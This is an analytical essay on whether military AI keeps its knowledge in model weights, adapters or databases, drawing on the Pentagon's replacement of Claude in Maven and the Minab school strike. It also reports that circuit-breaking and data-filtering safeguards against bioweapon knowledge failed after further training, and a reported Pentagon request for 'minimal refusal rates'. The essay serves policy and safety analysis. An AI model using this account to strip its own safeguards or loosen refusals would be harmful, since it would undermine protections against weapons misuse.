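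Most of the models in these experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the models an armed force could use in 2026, and none of the tests used military records. The results are good evidence that simply training a finished model on new reports is a poor way to teach it facts, but they are weaker evidence about how well careful training of a large model would work.

### Facts left out of training

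O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep facts out of the weights, to see whether a developer could release a model with little knowledge of biological weapons. They removed documents that contained suspicious terms from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge and no better than chance on one test of the removed subject. Even after further training to restore the missing knowledge, on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, they had substantially less of it than the unfiltered model.

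But the filtered models performed well when the input included the missing facts. The researchers tested this by taking 1,000 abstracts of biology papers, having another model write a question about each, and giving the filtered models the abstract along with the question. In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could make use of this by keeping sensitive knowledge in a database that only trusted users' models may search.

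A military system could work the same way, which supports the concern about inspecting a model without its database. But the test was easy, because the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially with the abstract in hand. It showed that the models could find a stated fact, but not that they could use it to plan anything.

### Training on rewritten documents

Training has worked better when the text is changed first. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) describes EntiGraph, a method in which a language model picks out the people, places and ideas in a small collection of documents and writes new passages about how they relate. After training on 455 million tokens of this text, Llama 3 8B answered 56.2% of questions about the collection correctly, up from 39.5%, without access to the documents during the test.

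*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) compares this with retrieval. Training improved the model's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, which is 80% of the 20.9-point gain from giving the original model a search tool. This is a demanding comparison because retrieval was nearly perfect at finding the right passages in this small collection. The two methods also worked well together. *Continual Pretraining on Encrypted Synthetic Data for Privacy-Preserving LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the same set of questions. Accuracy was 42% for the original model, 67% with retrieval and 63% after training on synthetic text.

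The earlier experiments seem to have lacked variety in their training text. A model trained many times on the same sentence may learn the sentence without being able to use the fact in it. *Synthetic continued pretraining* mentions the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B can't say what B is. Similarly, a model trained on target data could learn that facility 1001 is a clinic but leave it out when asked to list all the clinics in a district.

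Rewriting takes time, however, and each change to a record requires more rewriting. It suits background knowledge that stays valid for years, such as how an air-defence network is organised or what a type of radar can do. An armed force could reasonably put that knowledge in the model's weights and keep current positions in a database.

Training a finished chatbot on raw documents also makes it worse at following instructions. *DKL* (2026) avoids this by training the model's earlier version, from before instruction training, then merging the new weights with those of the finished chatbot. With this method, it takes fewer resources to teach a collection of documents to a model that already works well.

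### Documents turned into weights

A newer approach converts each document into a small file of extra weights, called an adapter. The most common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If W is a grid of weights in the original model, the adapter consists of two thin grids, B and A, and the model calculates with

W + BA

in place of W. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, W contains 16.8 million. With thin grids that are 8 numbers wide, the adapter needs only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The original weights stay as they are, and software can load or remove the adapter between questions.

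*Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) trains a separate adapter for each document in advance. The system then loads the adapters for the relevant documents instead of adding their text to the input. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) replaces this training with a second neural network that reads a document and produces an adapter in less than a second. On a standard reading test, a model using only the adapter achieved 82.5% of the score it got with the text in its input. It also almost always recovered a four-digit number hidden in a text of up to 40,000 tokens, so exact recall is possible, at least for a single number.

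Devine and colleagues extended the method to DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model 20 times larger than any that earlier researchers had used for it. Given a document's text up to some point, the model predicted the next token correctly 84.9% of the time with the adapter and 63.4% without. This is impressive for a document that isn't in the input, but it would be poor for coordinates. If a coordinate took ten tokens and each had an independent 84.9% chance of being correct, the model would get the whole coordinate right only 19% of the time. The true figure could be quite different, since the average combines easy words with hard numbers, and errors tend to cluster. Devine and colleagues expect that combining an adapter with the document itself will be most useful.

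Adapters remove several of the obstacles described above. An agency can replace the adapter for a revised report, delete one whose source turns out to be bad, and load only those that a user has clearance for. Raymond's objection to a single model trained on everything doesn't apply to a library of separate adapters. However, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Merger* that storing an adapter for every document can become unsustainable when new documents keep arriving, and they propose a way to merge several into one. An agency that merged adapters from different compartments would recreate the problem that Harding and Raymond describe.

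Such a library of adapters doesn't fit the first premise well, because the knowledge is in weights that are kept in a store that software searches. An inspector could confirm that the main model was identical to the commercial one without learning anything about the adapters.

### Stored caches

Other researchers leave the weights alone and save what the model computes as it reads. For each token of its input, a model calculates numbers that it stores in a cache and uses again as it writes. *Cartridges* (2025) trains a much smaller cache to stand in for a collection of documents, so that the model can answer questions about them without processing the text again.

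Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, made a separate cache for each document and tested how well it kept the contents as they made it smaller. These are two of their five collections:

| Documents | Model alone | Full text in the input | Cache half as long as the text | Cache one hundredth as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 37.5% | 87.4% | 81.1% | 77.3% |
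| Company reports with tables | 2.9% | 66.8% | 62.7% | 23.0% |

The patient records survived compression well, but the tables of figures in the company reports did not. Target records, with their coordinates, codes and dates, are more like the company reports. When Hardalov and colleagues used a search to choose which caches to load, the system matched or beat ordinary text retrieval with a quarter to a third as many input tokens. An armed force might adopt caches just to save computing time.

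Combining caches is less straightforward. *Cartridges* reported that a model could use separately trained caches together. But when Hardalov and colleagues loaded the caches for 20 patient records all at once, accuracy fell to 26%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Training the caches together raised it to 78%.

### The model still has to read

In these experiments, as in the tests on business databases, models with access to the right facts did not always use them well. In the test by Ovadia and colleagues, Mistral and Llama 2 could retrieve from the same articles, but Mistral scored 88% and Llama 2 scored 59%. Mousavi and colleagues gave three models the correct article about each obscure subject. The model with 8 billion parameters recalled 70% of the answers, and the one with 1 billion recalled 58%. The same target database is therefore more useful to a force with a better model.

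Retrieval also adds its own source of error. The review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) notes that when a search finds the wrong passage, the model will faithfully quote it. A stronger model might detect that a passage is out of date or concerns a different building with the same name, but only if something in its input or training indicates the problem.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) examines cases in which models with search tools fail to use evidence they could have found. It uses 225 facts that changed after the models' training ended. For almost all of them, every model gets the same ten search results, so differences in search don't affect the comparison. One model answered 24 of 103 open questions about such facts correctly without searching, so some new facts can evidently be worked out from old ones. Likewise, even if no database held a current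 report on a brigade, an analyst's AI assistant might make a fair guess about where it has gone from what the assistant learned in training about the brigade's habits.

Training can also stop a model from using a fact in its input. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. The treated models did badly on questions about biological threats even when their input included the abstract with the answer. A company could in principle use this technique to sell a model that handles target data badly. But the protection failed when the researchers trained the treated models further and then supplied the abstracts, so it would do little to stop an armed force that had its own copy of the weights.

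## Where do military programmes keep the knowledge in practice?

In 2026 the Pentagon replaced the language model on its classified networks, while the main targeting platform stayed in service. This resembled the index-swap test by Lewis and colleagues in reverse, since the Pentagon changed the weights and, as far as anyone outside can tell, kept the documents. The change offers a rare chance to check the claim about document stores against a working military system, although it wasn't a controlled experiment and nobody has published scores from before and after. Other programmes count against the claim, because their developers train models on secret or military material, or plan to.

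### How a language model fits into Maven

Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort in the 2010s to have software find objects in drone footage. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats Maven as a knowledge base with tools built on top. Software of this kind takes in sensor reports, imagery, intelligence reports, the positions of friendly units, weather, supply data and social media posts. It links these records and updates them in near real time. Users then build their own displays and automated workflows. Once a person approves a strike, Maven can pass the target and the order to fire to the Army's artillery control system, so nobody has to retype coordinates.

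Maven was useful before it had a chatbot. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 a team of 20 in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. The comparison is rough, since almost two decades of other changes separate the two cases. But Anthropic's Claude was added to Maven only after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, so it can't explain the reduction in staff. Combined data and older kinds of software probably explain much of it.

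*AI in Iran*, by an analyst at the defence research firm Forecast International, describes Claude as a significant but not necessary addition to Maven. Separate models detect objects in satellite images. On this account, Claude coordinates the other components and serves as a sophisticated interface, and without it staff would do more steps by hand. The analyst admits that his picture of Maven's internal structure is somewhat speculative, but it fits a 2025 description by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which listed Maven among the data platforms with embedded generative models.

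By 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every combatant command had licences. The CDAO's head, Cameron Stanley, said US forces used Maven in strikes on 13,000 targets over 38 days in the war with Iran, according to a page from Fudan University in Shanghai that cites Breaking Defense. That figure measures the pace of the strikes but does not show how many of the records were right.

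### Knowledge in spreadsheets

Much military knowledge is scattered among individual units rather than held in a model or a well-kept database. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied two jobs that software like Maven might take over, resupplying artillery with ammunition and planning a day's air strikes. In both, they found that writing the software would be easier than getting the data. Units keep much of that data in PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets of their own design, and the supply reports they send up the chain of command have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

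Staff have recently compiled even the list of targets for a day's air strikes in Excel and PowerPoint. They struggle to keep the two versions consistent, and copies at different commands come to differ. This information is certainly outside any model's weights, as the first premise of the inspection argument holds. But the premise also suggests that an inspector would have a definite place to look, and some of the most important records may be kept in dozens of places, in conflicting versions.

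### The replacement of Claude

In February 2026, Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. Anthropic provided it through a partnership with Palantir. (The isolated GPT-4 Microsoft set up in 2024 served intelligence agencies, which may be why Axios didn't count it.) Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded to be allowed to use it for all lawful purposes. Axios reported that a senior official conceded replacing Claude would be massively disruptive.

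On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using the company's products after a six-month phase-out. In Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026), Joe Saunders, the head of a software contractor, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff were delaying the change, hoping that the Pentagon and Anthropic would settle. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was also worried at first. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reported his account of how defence leaders realised that Anthropic had become indispensable.

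On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to bring other companies' AI onto its classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists seven companies, and DefenseScoop (2026) lists eight. Both include OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted an announcement that the models would run on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are above the highest level for unclassified data.

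"I'd say about 90% has transitioned," Michael told reporters on 10 September, adding that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reported that Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. If he was right, Maven changed models in well under six months. However, Saunders's forecast was for replacing a whole system, and changing the model inside an already approved system may be a smaller job.

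### What the replacement shows

There is no sign that the Pentagon lost its target records when it removed Claude, as it would have if Claude's weights had been the only place it kept them. In March, an official told Reuters that staff who had used Claude to query large datasets went back to answering some of those queries by hand in Excel after they were ordered to stop using it. The answers were still in the data but took more work to find.

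This result isn't surprising. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* explains that models on the Pentagon's classified networks could read secret records but not learn from them, so Claude's weights could not have absorbed the secrets. The replacement confirms that a major military system can work with its knowledge outside the model, but it can't show whether keeping some of that knowledge in the weights would work better.

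Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) reports that, during the dispute, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status that secures long-term funding. Palantir's software therefore stayed along with the data, and so presumably did the structure that defines for a model what each type of record means and how records connect. As with the files that Kim and colleagues prepared, a new model in Maven may have performed well partly because Palantir had already built this structure.

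Most of the reported difficulty in removing Anthropic's model from Maven came from what had been built between the model and the data. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Pentagon developers also stood to lose the AI agents they had made for sifting through large amounts of data. Prompts and workflows resemble written procedures, since they set out which records to consult, in what order, and what to do with the result. They are also military knowledge, so asking only whether that knowledge is kept in weights or databases leaves them out.

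Users had also built up their own knowledge of the model. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* points out that every model fails in its own way, and that people who have worked with Claude for months know its quirks. They have to learn a new model's weaknesses by trial and error, and until then they may trust it where they shouldn't.

### How reliable is Michael's account?

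Michael was a party to the dispute. When he spoke, the government had recently lost a district court case over the blacklisting and was waiting for an appeals court to rule. An easy replacement suited the government's position. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the government's victory two weeks later. Michael also didn't say what the 90% measured. It could be a share of systems, users or tasks, and the remaining 10% might include the hardest cases. The six-month phase-out period had already ended by then.

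He said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than both, but he gave no figures. In March a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often answered the same question inconsistently. The two may have been describing different versions, because AI companies release new models every few months. Users who compare a new ChatGPT with an older Claude learn little about what they lost in the change, since the new model could be better just because it is newer.

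Some forecasts of disruption also came from contractors and staff who had built tools around Claude and so had reason to stress how hard it would be to remove. It is reasonable to believe that Maven runs on other models, because Palantir or its users could contradict this if it were false. Whether it works as well as before is an open question, because neither side has published error rates or the time taken per task.

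An official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified chatbot service, which couldn't run custom agents or reach an inbox. This is one person's estimate, not a measurement, but a capable model clearly loses much of its value when it can't access the material people work with.

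### Military versions of commercial models

The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies give some reason to doubt the second premise of the inspection argument, that civilian and military users run the same weights. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the armed forces. These prototypes became the basis of the AI tools on the classified networks.

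*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a document about a special version of OpenAI's technology, with a clause asking for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was an early draft, that it rejected the clause, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later.

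Whichever account is right, the clause is about the model's behaviour. Making a model refuse less often doesn't teach it where any radar is. A developer could reduce refusals with further training, which changes the weights, or by loosening the instructions and filters around the model, which doesn't. A military model could therefore have its own weights and still get all its secret facts from a database, in which case the second premise would be false and the first still true.

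The unclassified service seems to use an outside model that reads local documents. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes a military edition of ChatGPT for paperwork such as planning, policy and logistics. According to Fortune (2026), this edition keeps the Pentagon's data inside its own environment and doesn't use it for training.

### The plan to train on classified data

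In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing an unnamed US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary, this was the first known sign that the makers of large language models might train them on such data. Earlier arrangements had covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

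The official said a copy of the model would be trained in a data centre accredited for secret work. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Before this training, the Pentagon would test how well models performed after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

Public reporting doesn't show that training on classified data has begun. Later news shows at most that suitable data centres may be on the way. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the two companies would run AI computers in data centres accredited for highly secret intelligence. Agencies could use them for training, but they need them just as much to run ready-made models. The Pentagon might also start training without announcing it, so the lack of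 news is weak evidence that training hasn't begun.

The plan conflicts with the first premise only if training would put decisive facts into the weights. The Decoder mentions surveillance reports and battlefield assessments as possible training data. A single report might give a missile battery's location on one morning, which is useless once the battery moves. Thousands of reports could teach a model how crews hide that kind of battery, what they do before a launch and which vehicles travel with it. Those patterns could hold for years. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* similarly suggests that a model might give better answers about situations resembling past ones that never became public.

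The planned test with satellite images also suggests that the Pentagon mainly wants models to learn skills. A model that learns to tell a real aircraft from a decoy can use that ability on new images, while memorising old ones would be of little use. This is still a guess, because the official's published comments don't separate skills from facts.

Training models on classified data would bring back the access problem that Harding and Raymond described. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, gave a similar warning to MIT Technology Review. If the Pentagon trained a separate model for each group of users with the same clearances, it would have to retrain all of them as the base models improved.

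### Unit 8200's Arabic model

Israel offers the clearest reported case of an agency training a language model on its own secrets. In March 2025 the Guardian and the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, had built a tool resembling ChatGPT and trained it on a huge collection of intercepted Arabic phone calls and text messages, largely from Palestinians under Israeli occupation. The journalists relied on former security officials and on a public talk by a former military intelligence technologist who had worked on the project. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the journalists could not establish whether the model had entered service.

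Dialect was a main reason for the effort. Commercial models learned Arabic mostly from the internet, which has plenty of formal written Arabic but few transcripts of private phone calls. A model trained this way may misread local slang or miss a threat made as a joke. Understanding a dialect involves thousands of small regularities that apply to almost every sentence. That knowledge belongs in the model's weights, and an intelligence agency can't supply it by adding a few documents to the model's input.

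A model also learns dialect more readily than facts because dialect words recur more often. Suppose an agency trains one on 10 million messages, and a local word for "now" appears in one message in 50, or 200,000 times in all. A particular person's new address might appear in only three messages, far below the 100 to 1,000 exposures in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. The model would therefore learn the word thoroughly but the address poorly, if at all.

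The journalists also reported that the tool was meant to answer questions about the people Israel was watching, which requires facts about individuals. The model could take some of these facts from its weights, but for recent ones it would be far more practical to search the intercepts and use the trained weights to interpret the results. If Unit 8200 works this way, its model supports the first premise for current facts. The model is also evidence against any stronger claim that secret data never improves the weights.

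### Chinese practice

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that China is experimenting with AI decision-support systems at the tactical and strategic levels. Published details mostly come from research papers, patents and procurement notices, which show much more about what Chinese institutions have tried or proposed than about what they use.

The best-known example is ChatBIT. The journalists James Pomfret and Jessie Pang reported on it in November 2024, drawing on a Chinese paper from that June. Researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research institute, fine-tuned an open 13-billion-parameter model from the US company Meta to converse and answer questions about military subjects. They used about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a tiny amount compared with the trillions of words and word fragments in a modern model's original training.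 The paper said ChatBIT came close to GPT-4 in ability, but it didn't explain how the researchers measured this or say whether the army had put the model into service.

A set of dialogues that small is better suited to teaching a model a style of answer and a technical vocabulary than to giving it a country's target records. But the contents of the dialogues aren't public, and by the earlier storage calculation, even a modest model can hold many facts.

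*Artificial Eyes* (2025), by the threat-research team at the company Recorded Future, describes a patent application from the same academy that goes further. The application proposes training a military language model on several kinds of intelligence, including intercepted signals, satellite imagery and reports from human sources. The model would then help at every stage of intelligence work. Organisations patent many ideas they never build, so the application is evidence only of interest in putting secret data into weights.

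There is even less evidence about retrieval. No Chinese counterpart to the American manuals and audits shows a language model searching an operational target database. Still, the army probably does not rely on weights alone, because Chinese developers know the technique well and the arguments about changing facts and cost apply in China too.

The table compares the three training efforts. The last two columns are inferences from the type of data, because none of the developers has published what its model learned.

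| Effort | Reported training data | What would go out of date | What would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| US plan | Surveillance reports, battlefield assessments | Where a unit was on a given day | How to read an image, how a force usually behaves |
| Unit 8200 | Intercepted Arabic calls and messages | Addresses, meetings, phone numbers | Dialect, slang, common abbreviations |
| ChatBIT | About 100,000 military dialogues | Unknown | Military vocabulary, the form of a useful answer |

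### Secret weights

Training on secrets also changes how a state must treat the weights. If a commercial model reads classified records but isn't trained on them, its weights are sensitive mainly as the company's trade secret. Once a model has trained on intercepted calls or intelligence reports, someone might recover parts of them by prompting it or studying its weights. Even if the agency only wanted to teach the model a dialect, it can't be sure that the model didn't also memorise names or phone numbers. The cautious course is to classify the weights as highly as the most secret document in the training data.

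A government could show inspectors a database's table of hospitals and withhold the table of missile sites, but it couldn't divide a trained model this way. Even if inspectors could only question the model without seeing its weights, an answer might still contain a fragment of a secret report.

The short argument about inspection assumes that inspectors can easily examine a model's weights but would learn little from them, and that the databases, which would reveal a lot, stay closed. This was reasonably accurate for Maven in early 2026. An inspector would learn more from the weights of a system trained on secrets, and the government would have nearly as much reason to keep those weights closed as the database.

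## What did the Minab school strike show about the database?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a missile strike destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Press reports, which rely heavily on unnamed officials, trace the strike to an American target record that still described the building as part of a naval base. If the reports are right, the missiles hit the school because its database entry was wrong. But the reports also say that an analyst noticed the change years earlier and that commanders bypassed warnings, so the database explains only part of what happened.

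### The building and its record

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been part of it. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore's CNN report, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, traces the change through satellite images. In 2013 the school and the base shared one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. In December 2025 dozens of people were in the courtyard, apparently playing.

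The school's existence was not secret. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

Two people briefed on the military's preliminary findings told Cohen and colleagues that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, had worked out the strike's coordinates from outdated DIA information. Most accounts say the record described a naval base. But one source told The Washington Post (2026) that officials had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target, while another knew only of an arms depot target in the same area. A no-strike query for protected category codes would have missed the school under any of these descriptions.

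### The note from 2019

Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in June that an intelligence analyst had spotted the error years before the war. According to ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of her report, the analyst was reviewing possible future targets in Iran and saw that the supposed naval site was now a school. One of Manson's sources dated the analyst's note to 2019. The analyst entered it in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Staff checked the site repeatedly in later years without correcting the record.

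There were other gaps. Manson's sources said that at least two databases in which analysts record what they see in images had never been connected to the official one. A US official told AP something similar, saying that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years ago but that the discovery didn't spread widely enough among military and intelligence staff.

The New York Times had reported that targeting staff used images that nobody had updated for seven years. That is far beyond the 90-day limit set in 2015 for images used to estimate civilian harm, but outsiders can't tell whether the limit still applied or whether staff used the old images for that estimate.

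### The warnings

On 7 July CNN reported that commanders had also received warnings from within the targeting system. The New Arab's summary of the report, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), says the alerts were built into the platform that staff use to develop targets. A summary by China's state news agency Xinhua, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), adds that both MIDB, the old target database, and MARS, its intended replacement, clearly showed that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use.

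CNN's sources said Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets quickly in the last days before the war. Analysts therefore updated the most urgent records first, such as those for missile launchers and aircraft, which could move and posed the most direct threat to US forces. Many lower-priority targets, including the school, still had old information in their records, some of it ten years old. Senior commanders approved strikes on these targets anyway. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two sources gave "expediency" as the reason.

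Checking mobile targets first made some sense, but it did nothing for a fixed site whose use had changed.

Central Command could hardly have cleared the backlog in the final days before the war, even by assigning more people or checking less thoroughly. Manson reported that US intelligence began updating several thousand old target records on North Korea when relations worsened in 2017, and that the work took more than a year. If the pace was 3,000 records a year, updating 1,000 Iranian records with the same effort would have taken about four months.

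### The strike and the number of dead

AP reconstructed the morning from videos, satellite images and interviews. After news arrived that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at around 9:40, teachers phoned parents and asked them to collect their children early. Some families had already left when the explosions came, and others were still waiting.

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that military investigators had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile. President Trump has continued to doubt this. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian harm in war, records at least two missiles hitting the school and a pharmacy beside it, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports three hitting the compound. AP found damage to at least five buildings on the compound but couldn't establish how many weapons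 hit the school itself.

The death tolls also vary:

| Who gives the figure | Dead |
|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as AP reports it | 168 in all |
| Iranian state media, as Cohen and colleagues report it | 168 children and 14 teachers |
| Iranian state media, as The Washington Post reports it | At least 175, many of them children |
| Just Security | At least 165 |
| Manson, in the translation by ИноСМИ | 120 children, nearly 200 people in all |
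| Airwars, as AP reports it | 157 identified by name, including 123 children; 157 to 168 in all |

Airwars has the most reliable figure because it identified each victim. Much of the disagreement is over the number 168, which some outlets treat as the total and others as the number of children. A total of 168 matches the top of Airwars' range.

### Who or what was to blame?

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who build target lists. The compound would have been a deliberate target, one that staff select and study in advance. Reviewers normally look at such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they see anything odd, they ask for image-analysis software to compare old and new pictures. Nobody Albergotti spoke to knew whether that had happened here.

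Albergotti concludes that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. This may be true of software that compares images or searches the web, but an AI system given only the official record would have had as little evidence of the mistake as a human reviewer with the same record.

In September a Bloomberg investigation, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, listed over-reliance on AI among the causes of the strike. Erfan (2026) summarises the investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, written for a newsletter that campaigns against the Trump administration. The headline overstates the findings, which also include flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. According to Erfan, the military relied on an AI targeting system for work that used to take human analysts hours.

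Even if no software chose the school, AI could have contributed to the strike by producing targets faster, which leaves people less time to check each one unless someone slows the approvals or adds staff. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

Commanders may also have skipped a check called target vetting. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's English summary of Manson's report, describes it as an optional step that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to omit this step on the first day of a campaign. Central Command did review its Iranian targets before the war, but it's unclear whether anyone requested vetting. Jack Shanahan, the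 retired general who first ran Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told AP that Defense Secretary Hegseth's staff cuts there had stopped its work on updating no-strike lists. Democratic members of Congress Crow and Warren, along with colleagues, wrote to Hegseth citing a May 2026 inspector general's report as evidence that the administration had defunded and obstructed civilian protection. The inspector general also found that hiring delays and a lack of guidance from senior leaders had slowed the programme. A Central Command spokesman quoted by TribLive denied reports that only one person at the command worked on civilian harm, but gave no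 other details.

The cuts can't explain most of the delay, because the analyst wrote the note in 2019 and Hegseth took office in 2025. Bryant himself says people at the Pentagon already knew the no-strike list was out of date. The cuts could still have removed a last chance to find the school before the war.

These accounts are largely compatible. The record was wrong because nobody had corrected it, the note didn't reach the people who could have, and haste made a late check less likely. The accounts differ mainly on which failure mattered most.

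### What is unknown about Claude

Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven at the time. Albergotti says it was used to scan and summarise relevant documents. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Public reporting doesn't establish whether the school was one of those targets, or whether Claude summarised its record or handled it in any other way.

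Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has an obvious interest in saying so. Even if it is right, the software could still have passed on an error, because a program that displays a wrong record exactly as someone entered it has worked as designed. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

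### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon's findings might answer some of these questions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to investigate. The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command kept it for further review. A US official told Cohen that the delay happened because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

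Cohen also found that leaders had not ordered a standard third-stage damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from DIA, examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources called the omission unprecedented for such a notable strike. The official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage.

*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that Congress was pressing for the findings in July. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). By contrast, after a missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and described the operation in less than a month, according to AP.

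Because of this silence, almost everything known about the record comes from leaks. No outsider has published the entry, so the public cannot check its category code, the date of its last review or the exact wording of the warning.

### What a search could have found

Suppose an officer had asked an AI assistant whether the site was a valid military target. The answer would have depended on which records the software could search. This table simplifies the reported facts into three cases:

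| Records the software can search | What it finds about the site | What a good model could answer |
|---|---|---|
| The official entry alone | A naval facility | It is a military target |
| The entry and its warning | A naval facility, with information that needs updating | It is probably military, but check first |
| The entry, the warning and the 2019 note | The same, plus an analyst's remark that it is now a school | Do not strike until someone has looked |

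The model's weights are identical in all three cases. In the first case, even a model that processes its input perfectly gives the wrong answer, because nothing in that input contradicts the entry. The model could in principle have memorised the school from an Iranian listing in its training text, but the experiments on memorisation suggest this is unlikely for a fact that appears only a few times.

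Inspecting Claude's weights before the war would therefore have revealed nothing about this error. If someone had then corrected the record, the system could have given a different answer about the building, but a second inspection would have found the same weights.

Opening the official database would not have revealed the error either. An entry for a naval facility in Minab would have looked like thousands of others. The inspector might have noticed that it needed review, but could have learned that the building was a school only from a source outside the database, such as a recent satellite image, the unconnected note or a local directory.

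The inspection argument therefore holds for this error, since examining the model would miss what mattered. It is less useful if the main cause was haste, because procedures and orders determined how quickly officers approved targets and whether they could dismiss a warning. Those procedures and orders are not in the model's weights or the target records.

### Would a wider search have prevented it?

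Some targeting experts hope that connecting the separate systems and adding more AI will reduce such errors. The Decoder describes one proposal, in which software would compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Bloomberg saw an unpublished Pentagon targeting document, revised in April, which says everyone involved in targeting should exchange standardised intelligence and not rely on local databases.

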